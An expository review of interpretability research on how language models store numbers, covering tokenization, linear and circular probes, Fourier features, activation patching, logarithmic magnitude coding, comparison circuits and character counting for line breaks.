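# Reading numbers out of neural networks: magnitudes, digits, remainders and intermediate results of arithmetic

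## How a network holds a number and how a probe reads it

Neural networks that process text represent each number as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand values that may mean nothing individually. Researchers can often recover the number, or a fact about it such as its size, its last digit or whether it is even, by applying a small trained formula called a probe to the vector. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Most of this research is on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which pick up arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. Some is on small networks that learn only one kind of sum, because researchers can hope to explain such a network completely.

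How well a readout works depends on which vector the researcher takes, and that depends on how the number entered the network.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This method divides numbers into tokens haphazardly. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) mapped the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary and found no clear structure. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not.

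Most developers now split numbers into tokens by a fixed rule rather than by accident, but the rules differ. Meta's Llama 3 has one token for each integer from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma use one token per digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) also lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen as using single-digit tokens, and OpenAI's recent open models as using tokens of up to three digits. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new vocabulary of 196,608 tokens for English, Japanese, Chinese and Korean that still splits every number into single digits.

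The number 375 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Mistral. For longer numbers, the direction of splitting also matters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When Singh and Strouse used commas to group the digits from the right (8,302,080), GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

### Embeddings and hidden states

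The network stores each token's embedding as a row of values in a table. In the 300-million-parameter models trained for *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each row has 1,024 entries. A token's spelling plays no part in its row. Before training, the rows for 375 and 376 are unrelated lists of random values, so any resemblance between them afterwards is learned. A probe that finds the digits 3, 7 and 5 in Llama 3's single embedding for 375 has therefore found learned structure. Mistral gives each digit its own token, so reading a 5 from the last token is not evidence of such structure. The useful test in Mistral is whether the vector at the last digit also comes to contain the 3 and the 7.

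That can happen because the network reworks its vectors in layers. Nearly all the language models here are transformers, and Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at that position. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. GPT-2-XL, the model Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, has 48 of these layers and then converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

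Information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at Mistral's token for the 3 in 375 can't depend on the 7 and 5 that follow, at any layer. Researchers therefore usually take the hidden state at a number's last token, but information about the earlier digits takes a few layers to reach that token. For this reason, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) averages its results from layer 3 onward.

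### Training a probe and testing it

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing as training a second model, the probe, to predict some property from the internal vectors that a finished model produces for many inputs. The first model stays fixed throughout. Levy and Geva's experiment is a typical case for numbers. They fed about 2,000 numbers, one at a time, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and saved the hidden state from every layer. They labeled each vector with, for instance, the number's tens digit, which for 375 is 7. They trained the probe on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the remaining 200.

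The split between training and test numbers matters most for embeddings. A hidden state for 375 changes with the surrounding sentence, so a researcher can collect as many as the experiment needs, but the embedding table has only one row for 375. In a model with 1,024 entries per row, the numbers 0 to 999 provide 1,000 rows. Unless some rows are exact combinations of others, a probe that takes a weighted sum of the entries can fit any 1,000 labels, even random ones. A perfect score on the training numbers therefore doesn't show that the probe has learned a rule, so it has to be tested on numbers that were absent from training.

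In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used 20-fold cross-validation, so that each probe was tested only on numbers it had not trained on. Accuracy fell to zero when they repeated the procedure on random vectors and on the real embeddings in shuffled order. They could not predict exact integers with an ordinary classifier that has one class per number, because class 375 has no training example when 375 is in the test set. They instead used a probe with sine waves built in, which comes up again in the discussion of exact values. Digits and remainders don't have the problem of missing training examples, because different numbers share the same digit or remainder. When 375 is held out, for example, 99 other numbers below 1,000 still end in 5.

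Belinkov describes a related check, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, of training a probe on random labels and measuring how well it predicts them. Flexible, nonlinear probes often predict them well because they memorise them. This is the main argument for keeping probes simple, and most number probes take one of three simple forms.

### The formulas

A linear regression probe outputs a single number,

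$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

that is, it multiplies each entry of the vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Geometrically it measures how far the vector lies along one direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, chose the weights to minimise squared error plus a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression. Their numbers ran from two digits to ten, far too wide a range for a stable fit, so they predicted the base-2 logarithm. For 375 the target is about 8.55. A logarithm is forgiving about size and unforgiving about exactness: an output off by 0.1 still puts the number between 350 and 402, but to land on 375 after rounding, the output must be within 0.002 of the target.

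A linear classifier probe has a separate weighted sum for each class and picks the largest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i\right)$$

The probe computes one sum for each class, so it needs ten to read a digit and two to tell odd from even. The boundary between any two classes is flat, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used both regression and classification on the same models. Regression estimated the log-magnitude of each number in a question, and a two-class classifier predicted which of the two numbers was larger.

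A circular probe treats the digits as positions on a dial, so that 9 sits next to 0. Levy and Geva assign digit $t$ in base $b$ the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

and train a matrix $\mathbf{P}$ with two rows so that $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$ falls as close to that point as possible. To read a digit, they compute the angle of $\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}$ and multiply it by $b/2\pi$. In base 10 each step is 36 degrees, which puts the digits of 375 at 108, 252 and 180 degrees. Each digit position has its own probe and its own plane. Both coordinates are necessary: 3 and 7 have the same cosine, about −0.31, and only the sine, 0.95 against −0.95, tells them apart. The same construction works for a remainder, with $T$ equal steps for remainder mod $T$.

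| Fact about 375 | Value | Angle on its circle |
|---|---|---|
| Log-magnitude (base 2) | about 8.55 | none |
| Hundreds digit | 3 | 108° |
| Tens digit | 7 | 252° |
| Units digit (remainder mod 10) | 5 | 180° |
| Remainder mod 2 | 1 | 180° |
| Remainder mod 5 | 0 | 0° |

### What "linear" can mean

Researchers may call a number "linearly decodable" if any of these probes can read it. The term can mean that the value increases along one direction, that flat boundaries separate the classes, or that a cosine and a sine are each a weighted sum of the vector's entries, although the digit itself comes from the angle they define.

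These probes can give very different results on the same vector. Suppose a vector contains the ten digits only as ten evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear classifier separates them perfectly, since each point lies furthest out in its own direction, and a circular probe reads them directly. But even the best linear regression gets hardly any digit right after rounding, because no direction across the circle puts the points in order from 0 to 9. It returns 3.5 for both 0 and 4, and about 1.9 for both 1 and 3.

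In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of three-digit numbers to add and tried to read the first digit of its upcoming answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. Linear regression did poorly in all 26 layers, but a linear classifier and a circular probe both reached about 92% accuracy in the last few.

This is easy to miss because papers use "linear" in different ways. Sun and colleagues use "linear probe" for the regression, which fails, while Fu and colleagues use it for the classifier, which is nearly perfect on many large models. Levy and Geva call their circular representations nonlinear, even though a purely linear map finds the plane. Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly. As claims about vectors, the two are compatible, because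 a vector with a thousand dimensions has room for a rough size along one direction and precise digits in several planes.

### Waves across the number line

A probe works on one vector at a time and needs labels. The discrete Fourier transform needs no labels, but it takes the whole ordered list of number vectors at once. Pick one entry, say the seventeenth, and write down its value in the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. Plotted against the number, the values form a jagged curve. The transform rewrites that curve as a sum of regular waves and gives the strength of each. Fu and colleagues do this for all entries together. Written out with cosines and sines, the power they compute at period $T$ is

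$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_{n} \mathbf{x}_n \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_{n} \mathbf{x}_n \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_n$ is the embedding of $n$, both sums run over all $N$ numbers from 0 upward, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Each sum multiplies every embedding by the height of the wave at that number and adds up the results, so it comes out long only if some entries rise and fall in step with the wave. A Fourier spike is a period whose power stands out from its neighbours'. In GPT-2-XL's number embeddings Zhou and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

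Components of a number's vector that rise and fall in waves as the number increases are called Fourier features. Waves with short periods encode the number's remainder after division by the period. A cosine of period 2 is +1 at every even number and −1 at every odd number, such as 375. A wave of period 5 is at 0 degrees at every multiple of 5, including 375. A wave of period 10 has completed 37.5 turns by 375, so it is at 180 degrees, as it is for every number ending in 5. Waves with long periods encode size. On a wave of period 1,000, 375 is at 135 degrees, far from 800 at 288 degrees but only 0.36 degrees from 374 and 376.

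A spike is a statement about the list as a whole. Whether a probe can sort individual numbers by remainder is a further question, and the answers need a fair scale, because guessing succeeds half the time on odd or even and a tenth of the time on the units digit. Fu and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which for $T$ equally common classes is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0% for a probe that does no better than chance, 100% for a perfect probe, and negative for one that does worse than chance. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 10% for remainder mod 2 and 50% for remainder mod 10.

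### Changing the vector

A probe shows what information can be read from a vector, but not whether the network's later layers use that information. As Yuchi and colleagues put it, "Probing reveals representation, not usage". To test for use, researchers intervene by altering a hidden state in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The most common intervention is activation patching. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes it, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites chosen hidden states with the saved ones. Zhu and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, saving states from 9999 + 1234 and patching them into a run on 5678 + 1234. Without patching, the model output 6912. Overwriting the layer 8 states for the whole first number changed the output to 11233,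 the correct sum for 9999 + 1234. Overwriting only the state at the digit 7 gave 6932, the correct sum for 5698 + 1234. Probes at such a position recover the part of the number read so far, here 567, but the patch changed the answer only by the change in that one digit.

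## How large a number is, in word embeddings and language models

The patching experiments in Mistral 7B changed a number one digit at a time, but most early research on numbers in vectors concerned the size of the whole number. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) investigated why NAQANet, then the best system on a reading-comprehension test called DROP, did so well on questions about which of two quantities was larger. Its F1 score was 89 out of 100 on those questions and 49 on the whole test. Nothing in its design represented size, and it was trained only on questions and answers. Perhaps the word vectors that NAQANet took as input already contained the size.

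### Size in word embeddings

Wallace and colleagues trained probes on three tasks. The decoding probe takes the vector for one number and outputs the number's value. The addition probe takes the vectors for two numbers and outputs their sum. The list-maximum probe takes the vectors for five numbers and picks the position of the largest. The five numbers are close in value, so a rough idea of their size isn't enough. The first two probes were small three-layer networks, and the third was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. For each range, such as 0 to 999, the researchers shuffled the integers, trained on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%, then averaged the results over five shuffles.

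Wallace and colleagues compared several kinds of vector. Word2vec and GloVe learn one row of 300 values per word from the words that occur near it. ELMo, an early language model, builds a word's vector from its characters. BERT, a language model from Google, splits words into frequent pieces. The comparison also included random vectors, a small character-level network trained on the tasks themselves, and a character-level network left at its random starting weights.

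| Vectors | Largest of five, 0–999 | Decoding error, 0–999 | Decoding error, 0–9,999 | Addition error, 0–999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23% | 293 | 2,883 | 410 |
| Word2vec | 78% | 19 | 333 | 21 |
| GloVe | 78% | 14 | 174 | 17 |
| ELMo | 88% | 13 | 62 | 16 |
| BERT | 62% | 29 | 432 | 68 |
| Untrained character network | 87% | 10 | 44 | 14 |
| Trained character network | 93% | 5 | 12 | 8 |

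The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. Chance accuracy on list maximum is 20%. The decoding probe had an error of 293 with random vectors, about the same as always answering 500, and an error of 14 with GloVe. GloVe's vectors contain no information about spelling, so the information about size must come from the words that surround numbers in text. Wallace and colleagues could not explain how training produces it. Linear regression also worked on GloVe, with an error of 23 on the same range, so much of the information about size lies along one direction.

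An untrained character network with random weights beat every pretrained embedding on 0 to 9,999, so a high score in the table doesn't necessarily show that a model learned about numbers in pretraining. A likely reason is that even random filters turn different digits into different patterns, and the probe can then learn the value of each pattern. ELMo also reads characters, so its good score may come more from the spelling of numbers than from anything it learned about them. BERT instead reads word pieces, which split numbers of similar value in different ways. With its embeddings, the probe found the largest of five numbers from 0 to 9,999 only 52% of the time.

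Poor readings can also come from the probe itself. Wallace and colleagues tried an "embedding" that contained only the number's base-10 logarithm. For numbers from 0 to 9,999, the three-layer probe missed by 276, worse than with GloVe, although the input determined the number exactly.

### Outside the training range

All these tests used new numbers from the same range as the training numbers. When Wallace and colleagues trained decoding probes on numbers from −500 to 500 and tested them on numbers from −2,000 to 2,000, the probes failed on every type of embedding. For numbers above 500, the BERT probe's output stayed near 500, while the word2vec probe's output fell as the true number rose.

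The probes also extrapolated poorly on the list maximum task. After training on numbers from 0 to 150, they had to find the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160. Accuracy was 14% with word2vec and 19% with GloVe, no better than guessing, and 65% with ELMo. The trained character-level LSTM reached 88%, and 82% on numbers from 151 to 200.

NAQANet had the same weakness. When Wallace and colleagues multiplied the numbers in its test passages by a random factor between 11 and 100, its score on questions about the longest, shortest or largest item fell from 68 to 32. Training on passages with altered numbers helped a good deal, but mostly by extending the training range to larger numbers.

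A probe that reads 0 to 500 accurately has therefore fitted the vectors in that range, but it may not have found a scale that continues beyond it. This is expected for word2vec and GloVe, which learn each number's vector separately, so nothing forces the vector for 1,700 to continue a pattern that holds up to 500. For the character-based vectors, it is harder to tell whether the vectors or the probe is responsible, because earlier work cited by Wallace and colleagues found that neural networks in general have trouble outputting values larger than any they trained on.

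### The logarithm along one direction

Zhu and colleagues studied the same question in language models, over a much wider range of numbers. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from two digits to ten, and fitted a ridge regression to the base-2 logarithm at every layer of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. The probe's output correlated strongly with the true logarithm at every layer, even the first.

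That is less impressive than it sounds, because the range is so wide. Each extra digit adds about 3.3 to the base-2 logarithm, while the logarithms of numbers of the same length typically differ from their average by only about 0.85. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has, and always gave the average logarithm for that length, would have an R² (the share of the variation in the true values that its outputs account for) of about 0.99. The probe on LLaMA-2 7B's first layer behaved rather like this, with outputs that formed a flat band for each length. By layer 10 the outputs also followed the true values closely within each length, and in the late layers they became noisier again.

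To partly address the concern that probes detect only a number's length, Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to predict a random number that had as many digits as the numbers in the question but did not appear in it. A probe that detected only length would do equally well on both. The probes did consistently better on the real numbers, so the hidden states contain information about size beyond the number of digits.

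A stricter measure is the share of readings within 1% of the true number, which stayed below 50% at every layer. Zhu and colleagues also probed eight-digit numbers token by token for the value of the part read so far. The share within 1% fell as that part grew, though less steeply in Mistral than in LLaMA-2.

They also tried a nonlinear probe, a two-layer network with 256 hidden units, which had no clear advantage. They conclude that models encode the value linearly, or nearly so. That seems right for size, but recovering the last digits would barely have improved either kind of probe's predictions, because those digits hardly affect the logarithm of a long number.

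To test whether the direction matters for the output, Zhu and colleagues pushed hidden states along it. At the last token of the question they took the probe for the model's own answer, scaled its weights $\mathbf{w}$ to length 1, and added twice the result to the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 2\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

This raises the probe's reading by exactly $2\|\mathbf{w}\|$. If the later layers use the same direction, the model's answer should rise too. They tested this on 1,000 additions of four-digit numbers in Mistral 7B, changing the hidden state in six consecutive layers at a time. In layers 14 to 19, the change raised the answer in 73% of cases, far more often than lengthening the hidden state did. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from the correct 6455 to 12515. The same change in layers 25 to 30 left that answer at 6455, and in layers 0 to 5 it produced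 gibberish.

The test counted any larger number as a success, so it shows that the direction affects the output, but not that a given push produces a predictable sum. It also covers only the answer at the end of the question. The probes could read the value of an input number at every later token, yet patching the hidden states at the words between the numbers had almost no effect on the sum.

### What a fixed error means at 50 and at 5,000

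Yuchi and colleagues measured the precision of such readings on numbers written in two notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They take the median error in the base-2 logarithm and convert it to a relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = 2^{\,\text{median}\,|\hat{y} - \log_2 x|} - 1$$

In Mistral 7B the best layer gave a median relative error of about 2.3% on these synthetic questions and about 19% on numbers in scientific papers. As errors in the logarithm, these are about 0.033 and 0.25. An error of $e$ in the logarithm multiplies or divides the number by $2^e$, so its effect in ordinary units depends on the number:

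| Error in log₂ | Relative error | Range around 50 | Range around 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 1% | 49.5 to 50.5 | 4,950 to 5,050 |
| 0.033 | 2.3% | 48.9 to 51.2 | 4,888 to 5,115 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 42 to 60 | 4,200 to 5,953 |

With the median error of 2.3%, a reading of 50 could mean 49, 50 or 51, while a reading of 5,000 could mean any of more than 200 integers. Half the readings have larger errors. The logarithm must be accurate to within 0.014 at 50 and 0.00014 at 5,000 for the result to round to the right integer.

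The 2.3% also depends on how uniform the questions were. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that their probes are overfitted to very specific prompts. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of only 0.56 on numbers in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. A single probe trained on both reached more than 0.998. So one direction works for both notations, but a probe trained on only one notation doesn't learn it.

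On scientific papers, R² was 0.51. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play many roles in these papers, and that the model may store their sizes along different directions depending on the role. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, obtained similar figures on ordinary web text when predicting only the order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm rounded down). Their best test R² was 0.54 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.55 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.69 for Qwen3 4B, although training R² was above 0.93 for all three. A near-perfect R² on made-up arithmetic questions is therefore a poor guide to how well the same method reads numbers in normal prose.

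### Logarithmic compression and Weber's law

A probe that can predict a number's logarithm from its vector does not show that the vectors are spaced logarithmically, with 10 as far from 20 as 100 is from 200.

Psychologists have long asked this about people. Weber's law, from 1834, says that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

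The constant $k$ is the Weber fraction. If it is 0.2, a person can barely tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120. Spacing numbers logarithmically, with the same blur at every size, produces this law, because a small change $\Delta S$ changes the logarithm of $S$ by about $\Delta S / S$.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, applied the methods of that field to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. He placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences such as "The number 30 is a quantity", averaged the hidden states for each number and measured the distance between every pair, 325 distances per layer. He then compared two formulas for the distance between $n_1$ and $n_2$:

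$$d = a + b\,|n_1 - n_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = a + b\,|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$$

The logarithmic formula fitted better at all 16 of the upper layers he examined, in both models. In Llama's best layers it explained 83–88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14–32% for the plain difference. A third formula replaced $n$ with $n^\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ means even spacing and values near 0 mean logarithmic spacing. The best-fitting $\beta$ was about 0.01.

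Larger numbers tend to have more digits, so the apparent compression could reflect digit count rather than size. When Cacioli separated the two influences, log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance in the distances and digit count for 8–15%. These shares don't measure the effect of which digits a number contains. All but one of the numbers above 10 in his set end in zero, so the set was unlikely to reveal a separate code for the units digit.

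*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reduced hidden states to one dimension and also found that the numbers were unevenly spaced, compressed much as they are on the human mental number line. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) examined the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside several image-reading systems. In the systems that counted objects best, a logarithmic curve fitted with an average R² of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a straight line. Neither fitted well in the weaker systems.

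Cacioli presents the logarithmic result as resolving a dispute with Zhu and colleagues, who called the encoding linear. But Zhu and colleagues' probes always predicted the logarithm, so there was less disagreement than Cacioli suggests.

Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from the training text. In 500,000 web documents he counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and found that the frequency of $n$ fell roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. The theory of efficient coding says that a system with limited capacity should devote more of it to common values. If frequency fell exactly as $1/n$, every doubling (10 to 20, 100 to 200) would contain about the same number of mentions and so should get equal room, which is logarithmic spacing. By the same reasoning, an exponent of 0.77 gives slightly weaker compression than Cacioli measured.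 The explanation is plausible but untested, because he did not train models on text with other number frequencies.

The models' answers followed Weber's law less closely than their hidden states did. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but its confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the two numbers than on their ratio.

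Cacioli also pushed hidden states along a magnitude direction. In Llama's layer 5, this changed the model's choices about four times as much as pushing in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had barely more effect than a random push. He infers that the layers with the clearest logarithmic pattern are not the ones the model uses for comparison. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral (2.9 times against 2.3). The magnitude direction is also doubtful, because with 26 numbers and 4,096 entries per vector, a probe can fit perfectly at any layer using many different directions.

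A model can represent other properties of a number in directions nearly perpendicular to the one for size. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Math, the direction for the size of the numbers 1 to 9 is at 88.8 degrees to the direction that separates odd from even. A probe for one is therefore almost unaffected by the other. This angle needs no special explanation, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The direction that separates primes from composites is at only 68.8 degrees to the size direction, which is expected because the primes below 10 are smaller on average (4.25) than the composites (6.75).

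### Which of two numbers is larger

A reading with a 2.3% error can rank 50 and 5,000 but cannot reliably rank 570 and 580. Yuchi and colleagues tried to rank the two numbers in each question by reading their sizes separately and comparing the readings. Accuracy declined when the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and was no better than chance when they were within about 15%.

Yuchi and colleagues got much better results with a different probe, a two-class classifier trained at the last token of the question to predict directly whether the first number was larger. It was right on 93.5–98.9% of held-out questions, depending on the model. For four of the seven models, it was far more reliable on close pairs than reading the two numbers separately, which suggests that those models had already compared the numbers by the end of the question.

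Yet when Yuchi and colleagues gave the models one worked example and then asked them the same questions, the models were right only 50–70% of the time. This gap is specific to small models and mixed notation. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 94%, and the models made no errors when comparing numbers in the same notation.

Part of the gap comes from the test's setup. The classifier learned from 8,000 labeled comparisons, while the models got one example. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always chose the second number, the correct choice in that example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the order in the example, Llama 2 switched to choosing the first. Its 51% therefore reflects copying a pattern more than comparing numbers. More examples helped every model, although pairs of close numbers remained difficult.

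Finetuning gives a fairer comparison, because the models then learn from the same 8,000 questions as the probe. Yuchi and colleagues did it once in the ordinary way and once with the classifier's loss added at a layer 90% of the way through the network:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ penalises wrong answers in the text and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ penalises hidden states from which the classifier can't tell which number is larger.

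| Model | Classifier probe | Answers, one example | After finetuning | After finetuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
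| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Ordinary finetuning closed most of the gap, raising average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding the probe's loss raised it another 3.2 points, which removed more than a third of the remaining errors, though Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The gain suggests that clearer hidden states lead to better answers. Yuchi and colleagues never altered the hidden states during a run, so the gain doesn't show how a model uses them when it answers.

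Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, did alter them, in Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the model prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and traced the comparison through its layers. At layer 13, the hidden states for different numbers lie along a curve, but patching a single direction was enough to change the model's choice. In layer 14 one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The hidden state there then contains the sum

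$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{v}_1 f_1(y_1) + \mathbf{v}_2 f_2(y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $f_1$ and $f_2$ generally rise with their size, and $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions. Each pair of numbers is thus a point on a plane, and a straight line on that plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

The model compares the numbers in stages. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of numbers or compare numbers within such ranges. Six neurons in layer 15 combine their outputs into one direction that encodes which position holds the larger number. When Hindupur and colleagues patched states from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, because the patch had transferred the information that the first number was larger but not the number 60 itself.

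This is much stronger evidence that the model uses these directions than a probe's accuracy is, but it has limits. The numbers in each pair had two digits and were at least 10 apart, so the model never had to distinguish close numbers such as 57 and 58. Hindupur and colleagues also note that they showed these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but that the model might still answer correctly without them.

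### A count that the text never states

A language model also needs some numbers that, unlike those discussed so far, don't appear in the text. Many documents in its training data, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of fixed width. To predict where a line will end, the model must track how many characters the line already contains, even though its input consists of tokens, whose lengths vary.

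Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break.

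After layer 1, a linear regression probe can read the count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count along a curve rather than a straight line. When they averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that takes six dimensions to capture well. A linear probe can still fit well because the position along its one direction can follow the count closely even if the curve also winds through other directions.

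Resolution is one of two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for representing counts on a curve. To predict a line break, the model must distinguish neighbouring counts over the whole range, such as 41 from 42 and 141 from 142. On a straight line with a fixed minimum gap between counts, count 150 would need a vector 150 times as long as count 1. Transformers handle such large differences in length badly, partly because they rescale vectors to a standard length between steps, which brings distant points closer together. On a curve, every count can have a vector of similar length. A flat circle would still put 150 counts only 2.4 degrees apart. Ripples into further dimensions move neighbours farther apart.

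The other reason is the calculation that follows. To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count $i$ with the line width $k$, which it has stored at the previous line break. Attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If both numbers lay along a single direction, the result would be proportional to $i \times k$, which grows whenever either number grows and has no peak where they match. On a circle, with $i$ and $k$ at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, the result is

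$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_k + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_k = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_k)$$

which is largest when the two are equal, whatever the width. If an attention head first rotates one of the two by a small fixed angle, the peak moves to counts just below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curve. Several work together with different offsets, because a single head can give nearly the same output for 5 characters remaining as for 17.

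The model uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer, predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In the aluminum example, subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model through training on the same kind of task. Early on, removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect, but it did more and more damage as the curve took shape. The curve emerged at about the time the model began to place line breaks accurately.

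Making the count easier to read from a model does not necessarily make the model better at using it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared several kinds of finetuning for line breaks. The average error was 4.6 characters after training on the task itself, 7.9 after training guided by a regression probe for the count, and 7.3 after training toward an idealised helix.

Once Claude 3.5 Haiku has estimated the number of characters remaining, it has to compare that estimate with the length of the next word. Both are small numbers, and Gurnee and colleagues found only moderate curvature for counts from 1 to 15. The two counts lie in perpendicular sets of dimensions, and a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, much as a straight line separates the pairs of numbers in Qwen.

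## Exact values stored as angles

Yuchi and colleagues read numbers from a magnitude direction in Mistral 7B with a median relative error of 2.3%. An error of that size places 375 between 367 and 383. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so a vector that also contains the units digit identifies 375 exactly. Around 5,000, the same relative error leaves more than 200 candidates, which the last two digits narrow to two or three. An exact reading is therefore possible without a more precise magnitude direction if another part of the vector holds the digits.

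### Mistakes in single digits

Levy and Geva first looked at the mistakes models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake on sums of 15 numbers. If a model stored the sum as one slightly noisy quantity, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the correct one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, it would give answers such as 831 or 834.

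They also asked Llama to pick the larger number in every pair below 1,000 that differs in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right on 94% of pairs that differ in the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. Llama was no better at comparing numbers several hundred apart than numbers less than ten apart.

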